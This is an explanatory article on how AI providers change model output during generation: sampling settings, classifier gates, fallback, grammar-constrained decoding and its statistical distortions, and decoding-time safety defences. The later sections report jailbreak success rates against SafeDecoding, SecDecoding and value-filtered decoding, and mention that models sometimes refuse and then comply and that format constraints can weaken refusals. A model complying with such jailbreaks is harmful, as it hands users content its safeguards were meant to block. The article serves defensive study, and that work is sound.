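# How AI providers change a model's output during generation: methods, detection, disclosure and the effect on evaluations

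## How a model's answer is generated, and where a provider can change it

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. A company that runs a model for other people, the provider, uses software to feed text into the model, pick a token from the probabilities, repeat these steps until the answer is complete, and send the answer on. This software and any filters and instructions the provider adds make up the serving system. Every answer that a user reads in a chat app, or a developer receives through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another), passes through this system. The provider can change the answer at several points along the way, and most of these changes don't alter the model itself.

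### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model works from its context, which is all the text so far: any instructions, the user's question and the part of the answer that already exists. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, lay out the arithmetic. The network condenses the context into one list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for each token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each comparison yields a raw score, the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

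$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary.

A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, might assign them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A provider that wants less of A can block it by setting its logit to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so A can no longer occur, and the probabilities of B and C rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The provider can instead subtract 2 from A's original logit, which makes the logits 0, 1 and 0 and the probabilities 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A can still occur, but B is now the most likely token.

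The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all three logits would change nothing. A gap of 1 always makes one token 2.72 times as probable as the other, which is why B is 2.72 times as probable as C in all three versions of the example. Lowering one token's logit spreads the probability it loses over the other tokens, in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

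### From probabilities to an answer

To turn probabilities into a word, the software first reshapes the distribution, then makes one random draw from it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes these two operations. Three settings account for most of the ordinary reshaping.

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three tokens of the example have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02; at T = 2 they have 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A lower temperature makes the leading token more probable, while a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Its weakness is that k is the same at every step, even though "The capital of France is" has one sensible continuation and the start of a story has hundreds. Top-p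 sampling varies the number of tokens by keeping the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In the example, k = 2 and p = 0.9 happen to have the same effect, which is to remove C and divide its probability between A and B.

Sampling methods cut off the tail because it contains many improbable tokens, and their small probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ calculates that if these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly include at least one, and the model then has to continue from that mistake.

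For the draw itself, picture a line of length one cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable. The software generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose piece it lands on. A draw of 0.50 lands on A under the model's own probabilities. After the subtraction of 2, the same draw lands on B. (Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.)

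The software then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit. One altered token therefore shifts the probabilities at every later step, including steps where the provider does nothing. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service system in which the draw of the next token might determine whether the system looks up an order, escalates the case, asks for clarification or denies the request.

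The loop also lets whoever writes the first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, because the model continues from them as it would from its own text. Some APIs let developers supply these words. Anthropic does not allow this for its recent Claude models, according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The restriction applies to developers, but a provider's own software still assembles the context the model continues from.

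Identical requests can produce slightly different logits because of how a provider groups requests together on its hardware. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed usually cannot remove this variation when someone else runs the service. Two different answers to the same question are therefore not evidence that the provider intervened.

### The general form of logit steering

Subtracting 2 from one logit is a small instance of something much broader. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the general case as

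$$P_{\text{served}}(v)\;\propto\;P_{\text{model}}(v)\,\exp\big(\lambda\,s(v)\big)$$

The score $s(v)$ measures how desirable token $v$ is, the strength $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. In the example, A has a score of −1, the other two tokens have 0, and the strength is 2. A's probability of 0.67 is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, which gives 0.09. Rescaling 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 gives 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, the same probabilities as before. Blocking a token is the extreme case, in which its score is minus infinity.

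The score can come from almost any source. A watermarking method computes it from a secret key. An experimental safety method may take it from a second model instructed to be unsafe, so that tokens to which the second model gives high probability become less likely. The score can also depend on the conversation so far and on who the user is.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat these methods as one family. It describes a decoding rule as choosing the distribution over tokens that maximises the average score minus a penalty, within limits on which tokens may appear. With no penalty, the result is greedy decoding. A penalty on overly concentrated distributions gives temperature sampling, and limits on the allowed tokens give top-k. A penalty for moving away from the model's own distribution gives the steering formula.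 The same few lines of code can therefore improve the prose, enforce a format or shift an opinion, depending on the score.

Blocking is much easier to notice than steering. In a hundred draws from the example, a blocked A never appears, which stands out if A was an obvious thing to say. Steering still lets A appear about 21 times, which looks odd only to someone who knows that the model alone would have produced it about 67 times. Camargo builds on this to prove that outputs alone cannot reveal which layer caused them. However, the paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial ends.

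### One request through a serving system

A provider can act on a request at seven points. The right-hand column shows where each one is relative to the decoding layer, the software that turns the logits into the finished text.

| Point | What the provider can do there | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Add to or rewrite the text the model receives | Before the decoding layer |
| Activation steering | Shift the network's internal values as it computes | Before the decoding layer |
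| Logits | Block tokens, or raise and lower their scores | Inside |
| Sampler | Fix or override temperature, top-k and top-p, or change how the draw works | Inside |
| Classifier gate | Refuse a request, halt an answer or withhold it | Before, inside or after, depending on when it acts |
| Replacement | Put other text in place of a finished draft | After |
| Fallback | Pass the request to a different model | Outside; the second model has its own decoding layer |

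When a developer sends a question to a hosted model, the provider can put instructions in front of it before it reaches the network. Many of these instructions are routine. Those that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own app in 2025, for example, give the model's name, its maker and the date. Other instructions compensate for a flaw in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the standing instructions in its claude.ai app, and left it to be corrected through training in future models. Anyone who tested the model without those instructions would have encountered the problem.

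The network next computes the logits. Partway through, the provider can add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal values. This changes the logits without anyone editing them directly. When Anthropic first described limits on Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, it listed steering vectors among the methods it might use. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after the release.

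The decoding layer runs after the model computes the logits. Logit steering happens in this layer, as do format masks, which block every token that would break a required structure.

The sampler comes next, and some providers restrict, change or ignore the settings developers request for it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that, on Amazon's cloud platform, the model's temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99, and top-k cannot be set. That leaves developers almost no room to reshape the distribution. DeepSeek converted the temperature developers requested for its V3 model, so a request for 1.0 ran at 0.3. In the three-token example, this would raise A's probability from 0.67 to 0.96. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. DeepSeek and OpenRouter both documented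 what they do, but a researcher who had not read the documentation could report the wrong temperature for their results.

A classifier gate is a separate detector that checks the request, the answer or both. The simplest kind blocks the answer or cuts it off. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and that the response marks it as a refusal. A gate can also trigger a rewrite. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system that holds the latest tokens (40 in the main experiment) in a buffer the user cannot see. If the detector flags the text, the system erases the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and generates the passage again. The user sees a pause and then the second version.

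After generation, the provider can discard a draft and show something else. Anthropic documents a similar process for developers who have turned on automatic fallback. If a classifier stops the first model midway through a non-streamed request, the response omits the partial text and another model answers without having seen it. The usage record still includes the abandoned attempt. On a streamed request, the second model continues from the first one's text, so the answer contains text from both models, with a marker between them.

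After a request triggers fallback, Anthropic may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model for roughly an hour. Those turns carry no marker because no model declined them, but each response still includes the name of the model that produced it.

### Where the decoding layer ends, and what training changes

Strictly, the decoding layer covers only what happens between the logits and the finished text. This includes format masks, logit steering, watermarks such as Google's SynthID-Text, and the buffer in *CARE*. Hidden instructions and activation steering act earlier, as did the first limits on Fable 5, while replacement and fallback act later. The distinction matters for explaining a mechanism, but users and evaluators see only the output of the whole serving system, and an effect from just outside the decoding layer can look exactly like one from inside it.

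Training, by contrast, adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits, so the model itself computes different probabilities. The weights stay fixed after training, and a provider can serve the same weights in several ways. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic puts additional safeguards around Fable 5, the version for general use.

A refusal can come from the model's training, which makes the opening words of a refusal highly probable, or from a gate, which stops the answer whatever the probabilities are. Anthropic tells developers that both kinds carry the same "refusal" label, and that another field identifies the classifier if one stopped the answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which was also on the first list of methods for limiting Fable 5, involves both training and a choice made while serving requests. It trains a small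 set of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged, and a serving system can apply those weights to some requests and not others.

The bare model is the trained model run without the provider's external safeguards, though it still needs a sampler. Aboulalaâ points out that the output exactly follows the distribution that training produced only if tokens are drawn from the unaltered probabilities. A test of a bare model at low temperature, or with top-p at 0.9, therefore measures the effect of the decoding setting as well as the model.

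Three questions apply to any intervention of this kind:

- Can a user detect it, from the text alone or from anything else in the response?
- Does the provider disclose it, and if so to whom: the person affected at that moment, developers who read the documentation, or readers of a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release)?
- What does an evaluation of the served model then measure: the abilities and tendencies of the bare model, the behaviour of the safeguards, or some mixture of the two?

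## Structured outputs: blocking tokens that break a required format

Software that calls a language model usually needs an answer it can read automatically. A booking program, for example, needs a date in one field and a name in another, and it can fail if the model wraps them in a friendly sentence. Developers therefore often ask for JSON, a text format for labelled data, and list the fields they expect in a JSON Schema. A model that receives the schema only as an instruction sometimes breaks it. Constrained decoding prevents this by giving zero probability to every token that would break the format.

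OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a GPT-4 model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time on the company's own test of complicated schemas. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, reached 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

### From a schema to a mask

OpenAI's simplest example is a schema for an object with one field, called "value", that holds a number. The text `{"value": 12}` fits it.

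The serving system first translates the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid text from smaller parts. Here the rules require an opening brace, the field name in quotation marks, a colon, a number and a closing brace. Rules can refer to themselves, so they can describe fields nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which generally cannot describe unlimited nesting and may fail to match brackets in deeply nested data.

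The software then has to match the grammar to the model's vocabulary. This is awkward because tokens often cross the boundaries between the grammar's units. For example, one token may contain both an opening brace and the quotation mark after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up the matching by analysing the vocabulary and the grammar's basic symbols together in advance. When OpenAI launched its feature, this kind of preparation took under ten seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and the system stored the result for later requests.

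After each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows next. In the example, `{` and `{"` are both allowed at the start, but another opening brace is not allowed after `{"val`. The software masks every other token, the softmax distributes the probability among the allowed ones, and the sampler picks one as usual. If the grammar allows only one token, that token is certain to appear, however low a probability the model gave it. If the format requires a number, the model can still influence which number appears, but it cannot write that the number is unknown.

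Anthropic and Google now offer the same service. Anthropic uses the same method, according to its *Structured outputs*, and keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use. Google's version builds on "controlled decoding", which Liu and Koo (2024) describe in *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*. The services accept different schemas. For example, OpenAI and Google support schemas that refer to themselves, but Anthropic does not.

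Output in a valid format can still contain wrong values, and Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to check the values themselves. The output may also not match the schema exactly. Anthropic notes that Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists only "Conversation topic 3", and that the response carries no error.

### Why masking changes the odds

At a single step, masking removes the blocked tokens and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The distortion builds up over several steps because the mask checks only whether a token *can* lead to a valid answer, not how likely the model is to produce one from there.

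Suppose a model starts its answer with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after "a" are valid, while all of those after "b" are. Out of 1,000 unconstrained drafts, 9 of the 900 that start with "a" are valid, as are all 100 that start with "b". So about 92% of the 109 valid drafts start with "b".

A step-by-step mask gives a very different result. It allows both letters because either can begin a valid answer, so the software still picks "a" 90% of the time. After "a", the software forces the text into a valid continuation, which the model alone would have written once in a hundred tries. Every answer is valid, but only 10% begin with "b".

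Rejection sampling, which discards invalid drafts until a valid one appears, would give the right proportions. In this example it would take about nine drafts per usable answer, and it could take an impractical number with a strict grammar and a long answer.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the correct rule for choosing the next token as

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\;\propto\;P(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\;c(w_{1:i})$$

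$P$ is the model's own probability for the token $w_i$, given the text so far. The factor $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely after that token, would produce a valid answer. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after "a" and 1 after "b", so the products of $P$ and $c$ are 0.009 and 0.1, and "b" gets 92% of their sum. Ordinary masking in effect sets every nonzero $c$ to 1. Calculating $c$ exactly is intractable because it depends on the model's probabilities for every possible continuation.

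The paper demonstrates the problem with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B complied about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% of the time under the mask. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

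The proposed remedy, called ASAp, begins as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of $c$ accordingly. In the a/b example, the estimate for "a" would fall from 1 towards 0.01 as samples accumulated. Park and colleagues prove that the method eventually reaches the correct distribution, but it can be slow. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with the model Mistral-7B. ASAp's total squared error relative to the target was 1.24 on one set of programming problems, against 2.26 for masking, and 0.80 on another, against 1.85. On six sentence-parsing problems it was slightly worse than masking. Results on individual problems varied widely. ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs on one problem, where masking produced 12, but only 69 on another, where masking produced 363. The first sample for any prompt is no better than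 with ordinary masking, so ASAp offers little to a provider that answers each prompt once.

This distortion matters less when the model would usually have followed the format anyway. Masking never makes a valid answer less likely than it was without the mask, so if the unmasked model gives a valid answer to some prompt 93% of the time, masking can misplace at most 7% of the probability. In the a/b example, only 10.9% of unmasked answers are valid, so the error can be much larger. Training a model to follow schemas, as OpenAI did, therefore reduces the distortion from masking as well as the need for it.

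The distortion also remains with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that speculative decoding with a grammar mask still samples from the step-by-step masked distribution.

### Leaving room for a refusal

A refusal is normally written in ordinary prose, which a schema may not allow. If a schema allows only the answers "low", "medium" and "high", a mask without exceptions would force the model to give one of the three even when it would otherwise have declined to answer. OpenAI's API therefore puts refusals in a separate field. A refusal need not match the schema, and the developer's program can distinguish it from an answer. OpenAI's 2024 announcement does not explain how the software exempts refusals from the mask. On Anthropic's API,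 a refusal also takes precedence over the schema. Researchers have shown that format constraints can weaken a model's refusals.

A schema can also give the model no way to answer "I don't know". OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's current guide, warns that a model may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema. It suggests that developers tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence in that case. Liu and Koo write that Gemini may similarly fill a required field from its training data if the prompt lacks the information. They advise developers to let the field be empty ("null").

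In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that constraints make failures "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

### The dispute over reasoning scores

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format restrictions significantly lower models' reasoning scores, and that stricter formats generally lower them more. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names (Last Letter), and tracking objects as people swap them (Shuffled Objects). They compared free text with three ways of producing a required format. In the loosest, the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the format. The other two were a format instruction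 in the prompt and JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON without enforcing a particular schema. They used nine prompt combinations to reduce the influence of wording.

Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. However, 60% of those JSON answers had parsing errors, so much of the drop may reflect broken formatting rather than worse reasoning. Parsing errors cannot explain every drop, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on Last Letter with almost none.

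Field order explains another part of the result. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response. Because the model generates text from left to right, that reasoning could not improve the answer. On classification tasks, where the model only picks a label, JSON mode was competitive with the other methods and sometimes better.

The paper's most relevant test of constrained decoding came later, when Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's new Structured Outputs with GPT-4o mini. The table shows percentage accuracy ± standard deviation.

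| Task | Free text | Format requested in prompt | JSON mode | Structured Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 ± 4.0 | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 87.0 ± 1.4 | 91.7 ± 0.7 |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9 ± 5.7 | 81.5 ± 3.7 | 76.4 ± 9.7 | 81.8 ± 6.9 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 ± 3.5 | 84.7 ± 3.0 | 76.0 ± 6.7 | 86.1 ± 3.3 |

Structured Outputs scored about three points lower than free text on GSM8K, one point lower on Shuffled Objects, and three points higher on Last Letter. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations. On all three tasks, Structured Outputs also did at least as well as only requesting the format, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that stricter formats do more harm.

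Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B for *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Structured generation slightly improved the scores, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. Kurt's main objection is that the original study used different prompts for structured and free answers. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

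Kurt also objected to the study's use of a second language model to extract answers from free text. The same recorded Last Letter answers scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The choice of extraction method changed the score by far more than the gaps in either Kurt's rerun or the GPT-4o mini test.

The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the rerun is weak evidence that structure helps. It covers one small model, .txt has a commercial interest in the result, and the four-point gain on Last Letter is only six questions out of 150. The two sets of tests suggest that a well-described schema that puts the reasoning first reduces accuracy little or not at all on tasks like these.

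More recent work suggests that masking still reduces performance on other tasks. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. It rewards outputs that have a high probability given the input under an unchanged copy of the model, and from which that copy could reconstruct the input. Across three structured tasks and three model sizes, this beat ordinary masking with greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. A masked model without this training can therefore perform well below what is possible in the same format, though the comparison is with a retrained model, not with free text.

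Providers have since changed the conditions that the 2024 studies tested. OpenAI now keeps fields in the order the schema lists them, and Google announced the same for Gemini 2.5 and later models in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field will come after a required answer even if the schema lists it first. Anthropic's grammar does not apply to the model's thinking, the separate text a model can produce before its final answer, so the model can reason without format constraints before it fills in the fields. Anthropic advises against asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field, because the request may trigger a refusal.

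### Side effects the developer did not request

Constrained decoding is unusual among the interventions in a serving system because the person affected asks for it. The developer supplies the schema and can check the result against it. Constrained decoding can also change how often the model gives each valid answer, which is much harder to detect because each answer looks normal on its own. To find this distortion, a developer would have to collect many unconstrained answers, keep the valid ones and compare their frequencies with those of the constrained answers.

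When a developer turns on structured outputs in Anthropic's API, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the model's input explaining the expected format. The documentation discloses this, and the developer pays for the extra tokens. A benchmark run with a schema therefore measures the combined effect of the model, the token mask and the added instruction. A schema that accepts only a fixed set of answers can also force an uncertain model to guess, and the benchmark scores that guess like any other answer.

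Providers disclose the practical problems well and the statistical ones less well. OpenAI's list of limitations at launch covered slow first requests, refusals, truncated answers and mistakes inside fields, but did not mention that blocking tokens can shift probability among the valid answers. People who use a developer's finished product may not know that it uses a schema.

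## Experimental safety methods that change token probabilities

Researchers try to make a model safer during generation by estimating which tokens lead towards harm and making those tokens less likely. They have to estimate because no grammar separates safe text from harmful text. A format mask can apply an exact rule, since a token either can or cannot lead to valid JSON. The safety methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can change the safety rules without retraining the model.

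An early example, *DExperts* (2021), adds two smaller models to the main one: an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. A token becomes more likely if the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does, and less likely if the expert scores it lower. Running the extra models made generation take two to three times as long. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a single scorer to predict from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. The paper also connects this kind of steering to reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Most later safety methods build on the idea of either comparing models or predicting the outcome.

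### SafeDecoding: steering the first words

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" by far the most probable first word, "Sorry" and other ways to begin a refusal are still among the top tokens. Their method raises the probability of these refusal openings in four steps.

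1. **Train an expert.** Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories and had the model answer them. They used GPT-4 to select the answers that refused, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those. This copy, the expert, is more inclined to refuse.
2. **Find shared candidates.** The original model and the expert each rank the possible next tokens. The software goes down both rankings together until at least five tokens appear in both, and it considers only those.
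3. **Exaggerate the difference.** Each candidate gets a new probability according to the formula below, and the software rescales the results to add up to one.
4. **Stop after two tokens.** The rest of the answer comes from the original model alone.

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)=p_{\text{base}}(v)+\alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(v)-p_{\text{base}}(v)\big)$$

The strength α was 3 in the main experiments. With α at 1, the formula would give the expert's probabilities. At 3, it moves each probability three times as far from the original model's value, in the same direction. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. The original model gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the expert gives each 0.5. The new probability of "Sure" is 0.6 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.3, and that of "Sorry" is 0.4 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.7. A refusal is now more likely, even though the expert gave both tokens the same probability.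 Although the formula works on probabilities, subtracting 0.69 from the logit of "Sure" and adding 0.56 to that of "Sorry" would have the same effect.

On a harmless question, the two models should give similar token probabilities, so the formula should change little. Xu and colleagues apply it only to the first two tokens because steering the whole answer could make the model overcautious and slow. Two tokens are often enough because the model continues a refusal once it has begun one.

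Xu and colleagues tested the method on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using six kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, the jailbreaks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without the method and 0% to 9% with it. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. Helpfulness fell slightly on MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten, from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

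The main weakness is that the model sometimes refuses and then complies, as it did in 31 of 250 responses (12%), though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. Their jailbreak success rates could also miss these cases, because they count a jailbreak as failed whenever the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. A separate rating by GPT-4 suggests that most of the improvement is real. With the method, Vicuna's average harm score was at most 1.44 for any kind of jailbreak, on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

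### SecDecoding: a safety signal from two small models

SafeDecoding needs an expert version of every model it protects, and its strength is the same for every request. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, address both limitations. They compare a small model with a safety-tuned copy of itself and add the difference between their logits to the logits of a much larger target model:

$$z_{\text{new}}(v)=z_{\text{target}}(v)+\alpha_t\,\big(z_{\text{expert}}(v)-z_{\text{small}}(v)\big)$$

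The strength now varies from token to token. With the paper's settings, it is

$$\alpha_t=10\,\big(1-e^{-10\,d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the answer, and $d_t$ is the sum of the differences between the two small models' probabilities for a fixed list of tokens typical of refusals, leaving out any that both models give a very low probability. If $d_t$ is 0.3 at the first token, the strength is about 9.5. If $d_t$ is only 0.01, as it might be for a harmless request, the strength is about 0.95. The last factor makes the steering fade as the answer gets longer, so a $d_t$ of 0.3 at the 21st token gives a strength of only 3.5.

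Wang and colleagues tested four target models with 50 harmful requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. All but Qwen2-7B were versions without safety training. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

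These rates also rely on stock refusal phrases, so they have the same blind spot as SafeDecoding's.

SecDecoding reduced the helpfulness of ordinary answers less than SafeDecoding did. On a five-point scale, Qwen2-7B scored 4.38 without a defence, 4.27 with SecDecoding and 3.75 with SafeDecoding. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 4.37, 4.07 and 2.29. SafeDecoding looks much more harmful to helpfulness here than in its own paper, but the models are different and the developers of a competing method ran this comparison. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 64.3% to 23.4% with SafeDecoding and to 63.6% with SecDecoding. These results are hard to interpret because just adding a safety reminder to the prompt also lowered the score, to 37.6%.

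The extra models slow generation down. Qwen2-72B produced 3.7 tokens per second normally and 2.5 with SecDecoding. Wang and colleagues raised the rate to 5.6 by adding speculative decoding, with the small expert as the drafter, and they present this as a 1.5-fold speed-up over the normal rate. But the normal rate was measured without speculative decoding, which would probably have raised it too, so the figures don't show that SecDecoding itself adds no delay.

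The paper also reports a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but four of the five rows in its results table are identical to those for Qwen2-7B, so the test is not reliable evidence that the method works on a commercial model. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a more general limitation, that the small models have to recognise harm themselves. If both miss it, they agree and the large model gets no safety signal.

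### Value-filtered decoding: changing an answer only when harm is likely

The main objection to steering is that it changes answers that were already fine. The general steering formula changes the probabilities whenever the safety scores differ, even slightly. Suppose three possible next words in a cooking recipe have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and safety scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. All three are almost certainly harmless, but steering with a strength λ of 10 still changes their probabilities to about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. Over hundreds of tokens, such shifts can change an answer's style, accuracy and usefulness with almost no gain in safety.

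Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, respond to this objection by leaving the probabilities alone until an answer appears to be heading for harm. Their method depends on a value function:

$$V_t=\Pr\big(\text{the finished answer is safe}\mid X,\,Y_{1:t}\big)$$

$X$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. The value is the probability that the answer will be safe if the unmodified model writes the rest. It resembles the factor $c$ in the correct rule for format constraints, with safety in place of validity.

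The filter removes every token that would take the value below a threshold, τ, and rescales the remaining probabilities. With τ at 0.5, it would leave the recipe unchanged. If the three words instead had values of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, the filter would remove the first and give the others probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The resulting distribution is the closest to the model's own of all those that exclude the low-value tokens.

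#### The guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter never makes a model less safe on average, and that it rarely disturbs answers that would have been safe anyway. If the unmodified model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, the value starts at 0.9 and the odds of harm are 1 to 9. For the value to fall below 0.5, those odds must rise more than ninefold. Among answers that turn out to be safe, the odds on average neither rise nor fall from one token to the next. Because they also cannot be negative, the chance that they ever rise ninefold is at most one in nine. The filter therefore disturbs at most 11% of the safe answers. A threshold of 0.2 would lower this limit to about 3%, and a threshold of 0.8 would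 raise it to 44%.

Both proofs assume that the software has the true value at every step and that at least one token always passes the filter. In practice, the value must be estimated, and Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the model's internal state, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human judgement on 256 of 280 examples. The network's estimates differed from the observed rates of safe answers by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the proofs do not apply directly to the system as built.

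They therefore calibrate the threshold. They take safe answers that the model wrote without the filter, note the lowest value the network estimated in each, and choose a threshold that would have disturbed only an acceptable share. With 860 safe answers and a 5% limit, for example, they would choose the highest threshold that disturbs no more than 42.

This gives a guarantee that holds however poor the estimates are. But it assumes that future safe answers statistically resemble the calibration answers, which may not hold if users start asking different kinds of questions. The guarantee also limits only needless changes, not the number of harmful answers that get through, so a poor estimator can satisfy it with a threshold so low that safety barely improves.

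#### What the filter achieved

The experiments used three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three public sets of prompts. For each token, the software draws one candidate. If that fails the filter, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated value, so an unsafe token can still get through.

The table shows results for HH-RLHF, a set of prompts from Anthropic. Without the filter, 16% of answers were harmful.

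| Limit on needless changes | Harmful answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 6.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 4.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 4.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 45 |

With the strictest limit on needless changes, the filter altered about one answer in six but did not measurably improve safety. It should have altered no more than about 5% of the safe answers, so most of the altered answers would probably have been harmful without the filter, and many evidently stayed harmful. A low threshold can let a token through even when the full answer will probably be harmful. In three of the paper's examples, the original answer was safe and the filtered one was not.

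To cut harmful answers to 6.5%, the filter had to alter more than half of all answers. It was still more selective than the other steering methods in the comparison, which altered every answer. The results include no case where most harmful answers were removed and nearly all harmless ones were left unchanged.

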